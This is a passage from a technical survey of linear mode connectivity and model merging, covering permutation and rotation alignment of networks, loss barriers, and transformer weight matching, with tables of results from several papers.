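The two ResNet20 rows explain the conflicting results. After training, batch normalisation uses stored statistics that don't fit the averaged network, so the loss of variance builds up from layer to layer. LayerNorm limits this loss by rescaling the activations for each input as the network runs. Singh and Jaggi used standard ResNets, which have batch normalisation, but Ainsworth and colleagues replaced it with LayerNorm in their CIFAR-10 networks. For ImageNet, they used standard ResNet50s and recomputed the batch statistics after averaging, as Jordan and colleagues had suggested to them. Recomputing these statistics is equivalent to applying REPAIR to the convolutional layers only.

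REPAIR also made the barrier nearly independent of depth in VGG networks. In fully connected networks on MNIST, a simpler version of the correction kept accuracy above 90 percent with up to 27 layers, compared with 6 layers without it.

Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that their corrected networks no longer lie on the straight line between the originals. The correction changes the weights everywhere except at the two ends, so the path is curved. Their results show that permutation brings the two networks into a useful correspondence, but don't establish linear mode connectivity in the strict sense. The collapse is still a concern in newer work on alignment, such as *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening* (2026).

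### Permutation methods in 2025 and 2026

Zhan, Li and Wu, in *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, study ReLU networks with one hidden layer that learn to imitate another network of the same kind. They find that as the networks get wider, the barrier after permutation falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern known as double descent.

*Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) compares weight matching with plain averaging in very wide networks. The table shows the accuracy lost at the midpoint, in percentage points, averaged over three pairs of networks.

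| Networks | Data | After weight matching | Without permutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 16 times the usual width | MNIST | −0.03 | 0.5 |
| Fully connected, 16 times the usual width | Fashion-MNIST | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| VGG-11, 16 times the usual width | CIFAR-10 | 7.0 | 1.3 |
| ResNet-20, 32 times the usual width | CIFAR-10 | 5.1 | 2.7 |

The numbers vary a lot from pair to pair, but weight matching had a clear advantage only on MNIST. The ResNet-20 result is also noticeably worse than the zero loss barrier Ainsworth and colleagues reported at the same width.

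The loss barriers without permutation were also small, between 0.01 and 0.09, but only after temperature calibration. The averaged networks picked the right classes but with too little confidence. Multiplying all the class scores by one suitable number before the softmax fixes this without changing which class scores highest.

To see why plain averaging can work, take a layer with weights W_A and W_B that receives activations a and b in the two networks. If the averaged network has ½(a + b) at that point, the next layer computes

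½(W_A + W_B) × ½(a + b) = ¼(W_A a + W_B b) + ¼(W_A b + W_B a).

The last two terms mix one network's weights with the other's activations. When two networks match perfectly, all four terms are equal and add up to W_A a. Ito and colleagues found that in very wide networks the mixed terms instead come close to zero, a condition they call reciprocal orthogonality. The averaged network then carries out both networks' computations with little interference.

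If ReLU also acts almost additively on the two networks' inputs, as they observed, layer ℓ of the averaged network produces

(a + b) / 2^ℓ,

where a and b are now the two networks' activations in that layer. With four layers of weights, the final scores are one sixteenth of the sum of the originals' scores, or one eighth of their mean. The signal shrinks, as in variance collapse, but a single factor at the end can restore it because the two contributions shrink equally.

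Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, turn this into a new goal for permutation. Earlier methods pair neurons that resemble each other. The new method looks for an order in which the two networks interfere as little as possible, by minimising the average over inputs of

‖W_A P b‖² + ‖W_B Pᵀ a‖²

for each hidden layer. A second version needs no data, because it replaces the activations with the previous layer's weights.

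Unlike in weight matching, the layers here can be solved independently. But each layer's problem is hard because P appears twice in each squared term, whereas a layer in weight matching is easy to solve once the others are fixed. Ito and colleagues solve the problem approximately by allowing blends of permutations, which are matrices of non-negative numbers whose rows and columns each add up to 1. They repeatedly move towards a permutation expected to lower the objective, then convert the final result to a true permutation.

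With temperature calibration, the new method gives low barriers in narrower networks than plain averaging does, which required up to 8,192 neurons per hidden layer in fully connected networks and 16 times the usual width in VGG-11. The calibrated loss also stays low throughout the triangle whose corners are the two weight settings and their sum.

Adding the weights instead of averaging them avoids the repeated halving, so the merged network's scores are close to the sum of the originals' scores. Ito and colleagues merged a network trained on MNIST with one trained on Fashion-MNIST. They also merged two networks that had each learned a different five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Weight matching works poorly on such pairs, perhaps because networks trained on different data have fewer similar neurons to match.

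When merging more than two networks, permuting A to match B, B to match C, and C to match A should bring every neuron back to its original place, but permutations computed separately may not do this. *Model Merging* (2026) compares groups drawn from five networks and finds that the choice of group can change the merged network's accuracy by about 20 percentage points. When merging only two of the five, permutations computed for all five together worked better than those computed for that pair alone. The best possible permutations for a pair must score at least as well as the joint ones on the measure the algorithm optimises, so either the search for pairs stops at poor solutions or that measure is an imperfect guide to accuracy.

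## Whether permutation explains low-loss paths between networks

The barrier between two aligned networks measures only whether averages of their weights perform well. A low barrier is therefore a weaker condition than the weights being the same up to a permutation of neurons, and it doesn't imply that the networks compute the same function.

### Same function, same weights or a working average

Independently trained networks generally compute different functions, and alignment can't change this. In Singh and Jaggi's experiment, for example, averaging the outputs of two ResNet18 networks raised accuracy, which couldn't have happened if the two networks had always given the same outputs.

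Conversely, two networks can compute the same function and have a large barrier between them. In the network with one ReLU neuron and the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 6)², the settings (2, 3) and (0.02, 300) compute the same function and have zero loss. Their midpoint is (1.01, 151.5), where w₁w₂ is about 153 and the loss is about 10,800. Permutation can't remove the barrier, because there is only one neuron.

If two networks had the same weights up to a permutation, aligning them would make them identical, and the loss would be constant along the line between them. On MNIST, however, averaging the aligned weights often gives a lower loss than either original network has, so the aligned networks still differ.

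### How close alignment brings the weights

*Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (Ito, Yamada and Kumagai, 2024) measured the distance between two weight settings before and after alignment. It tested weight matching and a version of learned matching that trains blends of permutations directly. The table gives average loss barriers at the midpoint.

| Networks | Data | Barrier, weight matching | Reduction in distance | Barrier, learned matching | Reduction in distance |
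|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | CIFAR-10 | 0.04 | 7% | 0.06 | 0% |
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 7% | 0.12 | 0% |
| Fully connected | Fashion-MNIST | −0.18 | 18% | −0.34 | 3% |
| Fully connected | MNIST | −0.03 | 20% | −0.04 | 9% |

Exact agreement would reduce the distance by 100 percent. If the unaligned weight vectors have equal lengths and are orthogonal, a 7 percent reduction corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.13, and a 20 percent reduction to about 0.36. A better search might find permutations that bring the networks closer. But these permutations already give low barriers, so low barriers don't require the weights to be nearly equal.

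As another check, Ito and colleagues estimated the barrier between two networks from the slope and curvature of the loss at each one, which is accurate if the networks are close enough. The estimate was roughly right only on MNIST. It was 7.5 for ResNet20 and 3.0 for VGG11, far above the measured barriers, so the loss stays low well outside the region that the local curvature describes.

### Aligning the directions that matter most

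Ito and colleagues explain the success of weight matching through the singular value decomposition of each weight matrix, which turns input directions v into output directions u and stretches them by the singular values s. Minimising the distance between two networks is the same as maximising

Σ sᵢᴬ sⱼᴮ (uᵢᴬ · Pₗuⱼᴮ)(vᵢᴬ · Pₗ₋₁vⱼᴮ),

summed over all layers ℓ and all pairs i, j. Directions with large singular values contribute most to this sum, so weight matching aligns them first.

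Ten networks trained from different random starts had almost the same singular values in their hidden layers, but different singular vectors. On a scale where 1 is perfect alignment, the vectors scored close to 0 without matching. Matching raised the score, especially for vectors whose singular values were above 30 percent of the layer's largest. The inputs to a hidden layer also lie mostly along those vectors, so those vectors largely determine the layer's output.

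An example shows how this can happen with so little change in distance. Suppose a layer has one singular value of 10 and 400 singular values of 1, so its squared weights add up to 500. Two such layers with unrelated singular vectors have a squared distance of about 1,000. If we perfectly align only the large direction, the squared distance falls to about 800, so the distance falls by about 11 percent. If all the inputs lie along that direction, the two layers now give identical outputs.

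Real networks fit this explanation much less closely. Even for the large singular values, the score between two aligned VGG11 or ResNet20 networks reached only about 0.2. The fit is better for fully connected networks, where the score between the averaged network and each original exceeded 0.8. Activation matching gave similar results, which suggests it works for the same reason.

Learned matching produced barriers about as low but hardly brought the weights closer. Its alignment scores for the large singular values were only 0.01 to 0.08, except for 0.21 on MNIST. A permutation can therefore remove a barrier without pairing neurons that have the same function. To tell whether a permutation reflects a real correspondence, we have to test it on something other than the pair of networks used to find it.

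### One permutation for many networks

*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* distinguishes three versions of connectivity:

- Weak connectivity: as described earlier, each pair of networks can have its own permutation.
- Simultaneous weak connectivity: for two sequences of networks, A₁, A₂, … and B₁, B₂, …, a single permutation removes the barrier between Aₜ and Bₜ at every step t.
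- Strong connectivity: each network A has one permutation Q(A), chosen once, and after these permutations there is no barrier between any two networks.

Strong connectivity implies weak connectivity. Permuting both ends of a line in the same way doesn't change the loss along it, so if Q(A)A and Q(B)B are connected, then A is connected to Q(A)⁻¹Q(B)B. The converse can fail because strong connectivity allows only one permutation per network, while weak connectivity allows an unrelated permutation for each pair, or 45 for ten networks.

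The researchers tested simultaneous connectivity on VGG-16 networks with LayerNorm, trained on CIFAR-10. Two fully trained networks had an error barrier of about 70 percentage points before alignment. With the permutation found at the end of training, the barrier was between 3 and 8 points at every stage of training. Weight matching applied directly to the partly trained networks failed to find a good permutation until about epoch 80, although one existed long before then.

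The researchers also split each run into copies partway through training, as Frankle and colleagues had done. When they split the runs at about the fifth epoch or later, copies of the same network ended up connected without any permutation. The permutation found for the two original networks then also aligned copies of one with copies of the other.

Pruning is an even more demanding test. Iterative magnitude pruning trains a network, removes the 20 percent of weights with the smallest magnitudes, resets the rest to their values from early in training, and repeats. The permutation found for two full networks, A and B, also aligned their pruned versions at each level, and did so better than weight matching on the pruned networks themselves. The researchers then applied the pattern of weights that pruning had kept in A to the permuted B. After retraining, B matched the accuracy of the full network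 with as few as 7 percent of its weights. Without the permutation, A's pattern failed at every level of pruning.

These results are good evidence that the permutations capture a real correspondence between neurons. The search used only the final weights or activations of one pair of networks, but the permutations it found also applied to earlier weights, other runs and the choice of which connections to keep. There would be no reason to expect this if the permutations only happened to make the average of that pair perform well.

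The evidence for strong connectivity is weaker. The researchers aligned A and B separately with a third network, C, and measured the barrier between the permuted A and the permuted B. This barrier fell as the networks got wider, but remained much higher than when they aligned A and B directly. They conjecture that strong connectivity holds in wide enough networks.

Ito and colleagues ran a similar test to compare the matching methods. If weight matching aligns the main singular vectors of B and C with those of A, it should also partly align B with C. It did, and the barrier between B and C was lower than with learned matching, as we would expect if learned matching finds permutations suited to one particular pair.

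### Very wide networks that need no permutation

In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito and colleagues found that very wide image classifiers lose little accuracy when their weights are averaged without alignment. They recomputed the batch normalisation statistics after averaging, chose the softmax temperature on a fifth of the test images and measured the loss on the rest. The averaged networks' accuracy rose steadily with width. It stayed high even when Ito's team shuffled one network's neurons at random before averaging, so the result can't depend on pairing each neuron with a counterpart.

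The proposed mechanism, reciprocal orthogonality, also differs from the one in aligned networks. It requires the mixed terms W_A b and W_B a, which combine one network's weights with the other's activations, to be close to zero. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* attributes the success of permutation to commutativity, a condition in which the mixed terms sum to W_A a + W_B b. Each layer then computes the average of what the two originals compute. Two identical networks satisfy commutativity but violate reciprocal orthogonality, because W_A b then equals W_A a. In the unaligned networks, Ito and colleagues found that commutativity failed in every layer except the first, while the mixed terms shrank as width increased.

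In the extreme case, A uses only the first half of the neurons in each layer and B uses only the second half. The averaged network then contains both networks side by side, each with its weights halved. The wide networks come close to this because most of their neurons are nearly inactive. If each network uses 5 percent of a layer's neurons and the order is random, only about 5 percent of A's active neurons share a position with one of B's. This small overlap would explain why shuffling does so little harm.

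Little overlap also makes ReLU almost additive, so that ReLU(a + b) is close to ReLU(a) + ReLU(b). High dimension helps too. For two random Gaussian vectors, the cosine similarity between these two expressions approaches

(3/4 + 1/π) / √(1 + 1/π) ≈ 0.93.

The similarity in the wide trained networks was higher still, so dimension alone can't account for it.

The size of the barrier depends on how the networks are trained as well as on their width. The main experiments used a weight decay of 0.003, and strong weight decay tends to produce low-rank weight matrices. When the researchers lowered the weight decay to 0.0001, VGG-11 and ResNet-20 had large barriers again, and neither condition of the proposed mechanism held.

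Ito and colleagues also considered whether wide networks tolerate any change to their weights. When they moved a trained network's weights in a random direction, by the distance between two independently trained networks, performance hardly changed at large widths. They argue that this flatness can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't predict the shrinking activations or the need to adjust the temperature. Even so, a low barrier in a very wide network is weak evidence of any correspondence between neurons.

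This work shows that the barrier can sometimes be removed without the right permutation. Permutation still matters at ordinary widths, where plain averaging fails and matching often helps. The experiments cover only small image datasets, the hardest of which is CIFAR-100.

### Networks built without permutation symmetry

If the arbitrary order of neurons causes the barrier, networks whose neurons can't change places should average well without alignment. Lim and colleagues tested this prediction with two designs. One fixes some of each neuron's incoming weights at random constants, choosing different positions for each neuron. Training changes only the remaining weights, and all networks being compared share the same constants. The other design replaces the activation function with

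σ(z) = sigmoid(Fz) ⊙ z,

where F is a fixed random matrix that mixes the neurons. The table shows the loss barrier at the midpoint. The "aligned" column is for standard networks after the matching procedure of *Git Re-Basin*.

| Network | Standard | Aligned | Mixing activation | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.29 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 0.93 |
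| ResNet, 8 times the usual width, CIFAR-10 | 2.64 | 0.51 | 1.49 | 0.03 |
| Graph network, classifying research papers | 1.48 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The networks with fixed weights did better than aligned standard networks. This supports the view that permutation symmetry is a major source of barriers and that matching algorithms often miss the best permutation. Lim and colleagues also mention other possible reasons, such as further symmetries that matching doesn't remove or properties of the new design. After training, the networks with fixed weights were still about as far apart in weight space as standard ones.

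The result for the mixing activation is harder to explain. Lim and colleagues prove that this activation has no permutation or rescaling symmetry, yet more than half of the standard barrier remained in every case. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* offers an explanation for this kind of failure. A symmetry can be removed from the architecture but still hold on the data. Suppose two inputs always have the same value, and one neuron receives only the first input while another receives only the second. Swapping the two neurons changes the function for general inputs, but on the data each can replace the other without increasing the loss.

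The paper measures how much larger the trainable weights must become for two neurons to exchange jobs. Let fᵢ and fⱼ be their fixed weights, and suppose for simplicity that training can add any amount to each of them. To imitate neuron j, neuron i must make up the difference fⱼ − fᵢ. If the fixed weights are much larger than the trained changes, a swap increases the sum of squared trainable weights by about

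2‖fᵢ − fⱼ‖²,

counting only directions in which the data vary. When this cost is high, weight decay and the tendency of gradient descent to find small weights keep each job with the same neuron in every run. When it is low, different runs can still assign the jobs differently.

This fits two of Lim and colleagues' observations. The constants had to be large, with a standard deviation of about 1 compared with 0.03 for the trained weights, and fixing only the biases didn't work. A bias gives each neuron just one number, and in a wide layer many of these numbers are nearly equal.

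But large constants also lower the barrier for a reason unrelated to neuron order. Both networks share these constants, which largely determine whether a ReLU neuron is on or off. As long as no neuron switches on or off along the line, a layer's output is linear in its weights, so averaging the weights averages the outputs. For a single ReLU layer, *Beyond Structural Symmetries* proves that the deviation from this average is at most of order β^(3/2), where β is the size of the trained part relative to the fixed part. It also shows that such networks stay close to their random starting features and can't learn some functions well.

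The fixed-weight experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of symmetry. Lim and colleagues also measured the loss along the straight line from a network's initial weights to its trained weights. The loss never rose along this line in any of 300 fixed-weight ResNets, but the same was true of only 26 percent of standard ones. Removing symmetries might explain the difference, but again, so might making the network more nearly linear in its weights.

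### What has been proved

Damien Ferbach and colleagues wrote the 2024 proof for trained networks with one very wide hidden layer. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2025) summarises the proof as using optimal transport to show that such networks are linearly connected with high probability after training with SGD. According to Ito and colleagues, the proof assumes that the neurons' weight vectors are independent.

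Independence lets us treat each network's neurons as a random sample of points from the same distribution. Optimal transport pairs the points of one sample with those of the other so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible. As the samples grow, they fill the same regions more densely and the paired points get closer. In d dimensions, for d above 2, the typical distance between partners shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d) for n neurons, so halving it takes 2^d times as many neurons. That is 1,024 times as many in ten dimensions and about 10²³⁶ times as many for 784-pixel inputs, unless the weight vectors stay close to a lower-dimensional set.

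In this limit, the two networks' weights would agree up to a permutation. The distance reductions of 7 to 20 percent show that the deep networks in the experiments are far from this limit, so their low barriers must have a different explanation.

Zhao and colleagues study continuous symmetries, starting with linear networks whose weight matrices are square and invertible. If such a network has l weight matrices, we can turn any zero-loss setting into any other by inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse at each of the l − 1 hidden layers. The invertible matrices of a given size form two connected pieces, one with positive determinants and one with negative determinants. The zero-loss settings therefore form 2^(l−1) separate pieces, regardless of the network's width.

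Swapping two neurons reverses the sign of the determinant. With at least two neurons per layer, permutations can therefore move any solution into the same piece as any other, where a path of zero loss, usually curved, connects the two. The path itself comes from continuous symmetries, so permutation only partly explains the connection. The number of pieces also depends on the architecture. Adding a skip connection to a three-layer linear network with one neuron per layer reduces it from four to three.

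The paper generalises the example with (2, 3) and (0.02, 300). If an activation function such as leaky ReLU allows rescaling between the last two layers, we can find two zero-loss settings with an arbitrarily high barrier on the straight line between them. Under a mild extra condition, this holds however we permute the neurons between those layers.

Bounding the weights also bounds the barrier between rescaled copies. For example, the barrier between the settings (2, 3) and (3, 2) is only 0.03. More generally, two solutions a distance D apart may lie on a curve of constant loss whose curvature is at most κ. When κD is small, the straight line between them stays within about κD²/8 of that curve, so the loss can rise only slightly.

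Symmetry therefore explains why many solutions are connected, but not why the connection should be straight. Zhao and colleagues suggest that SGD reaches only a small part of the solution set, and cite evidence that other optimisers find less connected solutions.

### The effect of the optimiser

*Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares two optimisers used for language models, AdamW and Muon. AdamW is Adam with a separate weight decay step. Muon is newer and makes the singular values of each update nearly equal. If training converges with weight decay λ, AdamW's solution has no weight larger than 1/λ in absolute value, and Muon's has no singular value larger than 1/λ.

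For sufficiently wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the researchers prove that the zero-loss solutions obeying each of these limits form a connected set, though the paths within it can be curved. The AdamW and Muon sets may overlap or be separate, depending on the data and the weight decay. For a network with only two hidden neurons, the researchers construct an example where every path from an AdamW solution to a Muon solution reaches a loss of at least ½. Two solutions from the same optimiser are connected at zero loss in this example, up to permutation.

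They also trained GPT-2-style models with about 30 million weights on five text datasets, then aligned pairs using permutations and rotations. Straight lines between models trained with the same optimiser still had barriers in validation loss of 0.26 to 0.45 for AdamW and 0.18 to 0.43 for Muon. Adding one trained bend to the path reduced the barriers to between 0.01 and 0.06. The bend is a third set of weights optimised to keep the loss low, so this shows only that a low-loss path exists, which is weaker than linear mode connectivity.

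A bent path also connected AdamW models to Muon models. In one example with somewhat larger models, the loss was 3.51 at the AdamW end and 3.48 at the Muon end, and it stayed at or below 3.55 at the reported points. Along the path, the stable rank of one weight matrix (the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared one) rose from 61 to 140. Permuting neurons doesn't change a matrix's singular values, so no permutation could have made these two models' weights agree.

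## Aligning transformers with rotations and other invertible maps

Two separately trained transformers can use different coordinates inside every attention head and throughout the residual stream. Permutations can correct only a small part of this difference, so to align the models properly, we also have to estimate rotations and other invertible matrices.

### What permutation leaves behind

Verma and Elbayad (2024), in *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations*, aligned five copies of BERT, a text model trained to fill in masked words. The copies started from different random weights and were trained on the same data in different orders. For each of the ten pairs of copies, Verma and Elbayad matched the feed-forward neurons and attention features whose activations were most correlated on 100,000 sentences from books. In attention layers, they first found the best order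 of features for every possible pair of heads, then used the scores of those orders to choose which heads to pair.

This reduced the averaged model's perplexity on masked words to about a seventh of what plain averaging gave. But the loss barrier was still 3.71, and the average correlation between matched features never exceeded 0.3.

The residual stream was harder to align. Because of the skip connections, all of BERT's layers must share a single permutation of the stream. When Verma and Elbayad permuted only the stream, using permutations estimated from the activations, they raised the barrier from 4.95 to between 7.3 and 7.6. Separate permutations for each layer raised it to 9.38, even though they have far more freedom because they don't have to preserve the function.

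A permutation can only pair one coordinate with another, so if two models store their features in unrelated directions, no permutation will align those directions. This fits Sweeney's finding that very few stream coordinates have stable counterparts in separately pretrained models, but it doesn't explain why permuting the stream did more harm than leaving it alone.

### Averaging heads that use different coordinates

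Maurya, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment*, show how averaging can damage two attention heads that compute exactly the same scores. Suppose one head has query and key matrices W_Q and W_K, and the other has W_QM and W_KM⁻ᵀ. Both have the same QK product, W_QW_Kᵀ. If we average the query matrices and the key matrices separately, the new product is

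¼ W_Q (I + M)(I + M⁻¹) W_Kᵀ.

If M multiplies everything by 10, the averaged head's query-key product is about three times the original, so its attention is much too concentrated. If M rotates every pair of coordinates by an angle φ, the product is multiplied by (1 + cos φ)/2. This halves the scores at 90 degrees and makes them all zero at 180 degrees, so that the head attends equally to every position.

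One solution is to average the products instead of the separate matrices. Maurya and colleagues go further and fit each merged product to data. They work through the network in order, using the partly merged model's activations, so each new product can compensate for earlier errors. They then use singular value decomposition to split each product back into two matrices.

The merged product may not fit into the original head. For a head of width k, each product has rank at most k, but the average of two can have rank 2k. Maurya and colleagues therefore either discard the smallest singular values or widen the head. They merge models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, so the models' streams should already have nearly the same coordinates. Their results don't show whether independently trained transformers can be aligned.

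### Estimating the rotation of the stream

For independently trained models, the first step is to find one rotation for the whole stream. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, do this from the weights alone. They fold the normalisation gains into the neighbouring matrices, so that any rotation preserves the function. They then collect the weights that read from or write to the stream into two tall matrices, R_A and R_B. Each row is a vector in the stream's coordinates, such as the embedding of one token or the outgoing weights of one neuron. The best rotation G minimises

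‖R_A − R_BG‖².

This is called the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution. As in weight matching, this is the same as maximising an inner product, here that of R_BG and R_A. Let the singular value decomposition of R_BᵀR_A be UΣVᵀ. The inner product is then

s₁q₁₁ + s₂q₂₂ + … + s_dq_dd,

where the sᵢ are the singular values and Q = VᵀGᵀU. Since Q is orthogonal, none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is therefore largest when Q is the identity, which gives

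G = UVᵀ.

For example, let R_A have rows (1, 0) and (0, 2), and let R_B have rows (0, 1) and (−2, 0). Then R_BᵀR_A has rows (0, −4) and (1, 0), with singular values 4 and 1. Replacing both singular values with 1 gives G, with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). Since R_BG = R_A, applying G to R_B raises its inner product with R_A from 0 to 5. The only nontrivial permutation, swapping the two coordinates, would lower it from 0 to −3.

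The rows of R_A and R_B have to correspond. With a shared vocabulary, the embedding rows already do, because each row represents the same token in both models. Rows from neurons and heads correspond only after we match those neurons and heads, which requires the rotation. Theus and colleagues therefore repeat the steps several times. In small vision transformers, the barrier fell steadily for about five rounds. Repeating the steps did not help significantly when they used a permutation of the stream instead of a rotation.

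### Matching heads and neurons

Theus and colleagues compare heads through their QK and OV products. The cost of pairing head i of model A with head j of model B is

‖QKᵢᴬ − GᵀQKⱼᴮG‖² + ‖OVᵢᴬ − GᵀOVⱼᴮG‖².

Invertible maps inside a head don't change either product, so the cost doesn't depend on the coordinates each head uses. Solving a linear assignment problem then gives the pairing of heads with the lowest total cost. After B's weights are rotated by G, feed-forward neurons are matched by their incoming and outgoing weights, as in ordinary weight matching.

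If we want to average the four matrices of a head and not its products, we also have to align the coordinates inside each matched pair. Tran and colleagues look for the invertible matrix U that minimises

‖W_Qᴬ − W_QᴮUᵀ‖² + ‖W_Kᴬ − W_KᴮU⁻¹‖².

Because the second term contains an inverse, there is no simple formula for the solution. They therefore start from the best orthogonal matrix, which the Procrustes method gives directly, and improve it by gradient descent. With rotary position embeddings, the problem splits into a search over a single number for each pair of coordinates. They also prove that, for one attention layer with rotary embeddings, these maps and reorderings of the heads account for all equivalent weight settings, provided that the matrices have full rank and no two heads compute the same scores.

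Tran and colleagues tested each step on six-layer models with four heads, retraining only the first attention layer from different random starts. On average, the head order their method chose ranked between second and fifth of the 24 possible orders. Matching the order alone left 62 to 91 percent of the loss barrier. Adding rotations inside the heads gave most of the benefit, leaving 10 to 16 percent, and general invertible maps left 7 to 12 percent.

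Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers*, use only rotations inside the attention heads. They can then solve for each rotation exactly, which makes the method fast and easy to add to existing merging methods. They also permute the feed-forward neurons but leave the residual stream unchanged. They report better merged models on language and vision tasks, even when they match only some of the parameters.

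### Learned matching

Learned matching can train the rotation together with the permutations to lower the averaged network's loss. Theus and colleagues do this as follows:

1. Start with the rotation, head order and neuron order from weight matching, and store each as a matrix of freely adjustable numbers.
2. Replace each stored matrix with the nearest valid one. For the rotation, this means setting all the singular values to 1. For an ordering, it means solving an assignment problem.
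3. Apply these maps to model B, which leaves its function unchanged.
4. Draw a number λ between 0.4 and 0.6, and mix the models in the proportions λ and 1 − λ.
5. Measure the mixed model's loss on a batch of training data.
6. Use the gradient of this loss to update the stored matrices, and return to step 2.

Only these maps change the weights of A and B. The gradient through the rotation step is exact, but the orderings need the straight-through estimator, as in permutation-only learned matching.

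The range of λ also matters. Fixing λ at 0.5 gave a low loss at the midpoint but a higher loss on either side. Drawing λ from the whole interval between 0 and 1 gave higher barriers than drawing it from the narrow range.

### Small transformers trained from scratch

Theus and colleagues trained vision transformers from four random seeds on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each with six layers, eight heads and a 256-dimensional residual stream. They also trained two small GPT-2-style language models on BookCorpus, each with six layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. The table gives the loss barriers on test data. In it, "activation matching" refers to Verma and Elbayad's method.

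| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GPT-2, BookCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching with a rotation | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, permuting the stream | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, rotating the stream | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Learned rotations completely removed the barrier between the vision transformers. Between the language models, a barrier of 0.41 in loss remained, enough to raise perplexity by about 50 percent. Zhang and colleagues, comparing AdamW and Muon, reran the method on similar models with five random seeds and found barriers of 0.34 and 0.32 on BookCorpus, so the result appears reproducible.

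Weight matching removed 64 to 79 percent of the barrier without using any data. Learned matching then adjusted mainly the rotation and left the order of heads and neurons essentially unchanged. A rotation turns each of a set of independent planes by some angle. For the rotation from weight matching, these angles were spread almost evenly around the circle, so it was far from the identity. Most of the angles in learned matching's correction were below 45 degrees. If they were spread evenly between 0 and 45 degrees, a typical vector would keep a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with its position after weight matching.

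The fact that the orderings didn't change during training is weaker evidence that weight matching had found the right ones. A stored matrix can change a lot before its nearest permutation changes, so training may have been unable to improve the orderings.

The same method can align models of different widths. Theus and colleagues used a rectangular matrix that preserves lengths to match a vision transformer with a 256-dimensional residual stream to one with 512 dimensions. Along the path between the two models, the loss rose noticeably near the smaller one, but there was no barrier in the part closer to the larger one.

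These paths are straight only after both models are rewritten. Folding replaces each gain and matrix with their product, and averaging these products differs from averaging the gains and matrices separately. Tran and colleagues therefore describe the result for LayerNorm models as a variant of linear mode connectivity. According to Zhang and colleagues, the method also rewrites each head as its QK and OV products. If it averages those products, a head of width 32 in the vision transformers could have rank 64 at the midpoint, more than the original architecture allows.

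Tran and colleagues also tested their data-free matching on models with all the attention and feed-forward layers retrained. They found low barriers on small datasets but not on ImageNet, WikiText-103, enwik8 or the One Billion Word benchmark, despite trying many head orders and seeds. Their method doesn't rotate the residual stream, so it may have missed a better alignment. They point out that nobody has a general way to prove an alignment is the best possible, which makes it very hard to show that two models cannot be connected.

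Viet-Hoang Tran is also the first author of a 2025 paper that Li and Shen cite as extending linear mode connectivity to mixture-of-experts models. These models replace a feed-forward layer with several smaller networks, called experts, and a router that selects which experts process each token. Reordering the experts and the router's outputs together leaves the model's function unchanged, so aligning two such models means matching whole experts as well as the neurons inside them.

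### Public checkpoints

Li and Shen applied learned matching to pretrained models that other groups had released. They kept the orderings from weight matching and trained only the continuous maps, which are the stream's rotation and scale and the invertible maps inside each head.

Instead of correcting the rotation after every step, they write it as

G = (I − S)⁻¹(I + S), where Sᵀ = −S.

This formula, the Cayley transform, always gives an orthogonal matrix, so gradient descent can change S freely. In two dimensions, if S has off-diagonal entries −a and a, G is a rotation by 2 arctan a. Li and Shen found the Cayley transform more stable than the correction step that Theus and colleagues use.

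The method also transforms both models instead of only B. This adds no real freedom, because rotating A by G_A and B by G_B gives an averaged network that computes the same function as leaving A in place and rotating B by G_BG_Aᵀ. The same cancellation works inside each head. Even so, training both sets of maps lowered the barrier from 1.05 to 0.82 for ViT-Base and from 0.27 to 0.18 for Pythia-160M, so the benefit must come from easier optimisation.

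The table compares the methods. Li and Shen measure image models on ImageNet and language models on WikiText, and subtract the unweighted average of the two endpoint losses. A dash means they give no figure.

| Models | Plain averaging | Weight matching | Learned matching of Theus and colleagues | Li and Shen's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 6.57 | 6.50 | 2.00 | 0.82 |
| ViT-Large | 6.47 | 6.48 | 1.23 | 0.66 |
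| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | – | – | 0.18 |
| Hugging Face 1.8B | 7.50 | – | – | 0.55 |
| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | – | – | 1.53 |

Along the path between the two ViT-Large models, accuracy never fell below 69.4 percent. That was well below the 85.8 and 83.0 percent at the ends, but plain averaging reduced accuracy to about 0.1 percent, the level of random guessing among 1,000 classes. The method worked less well for OLMo-7B, whose perplexity was about 11 at each end and 52 at the midpoint. Li and Shen suggest that training data, initialisation and the course of training may matter as well as size.

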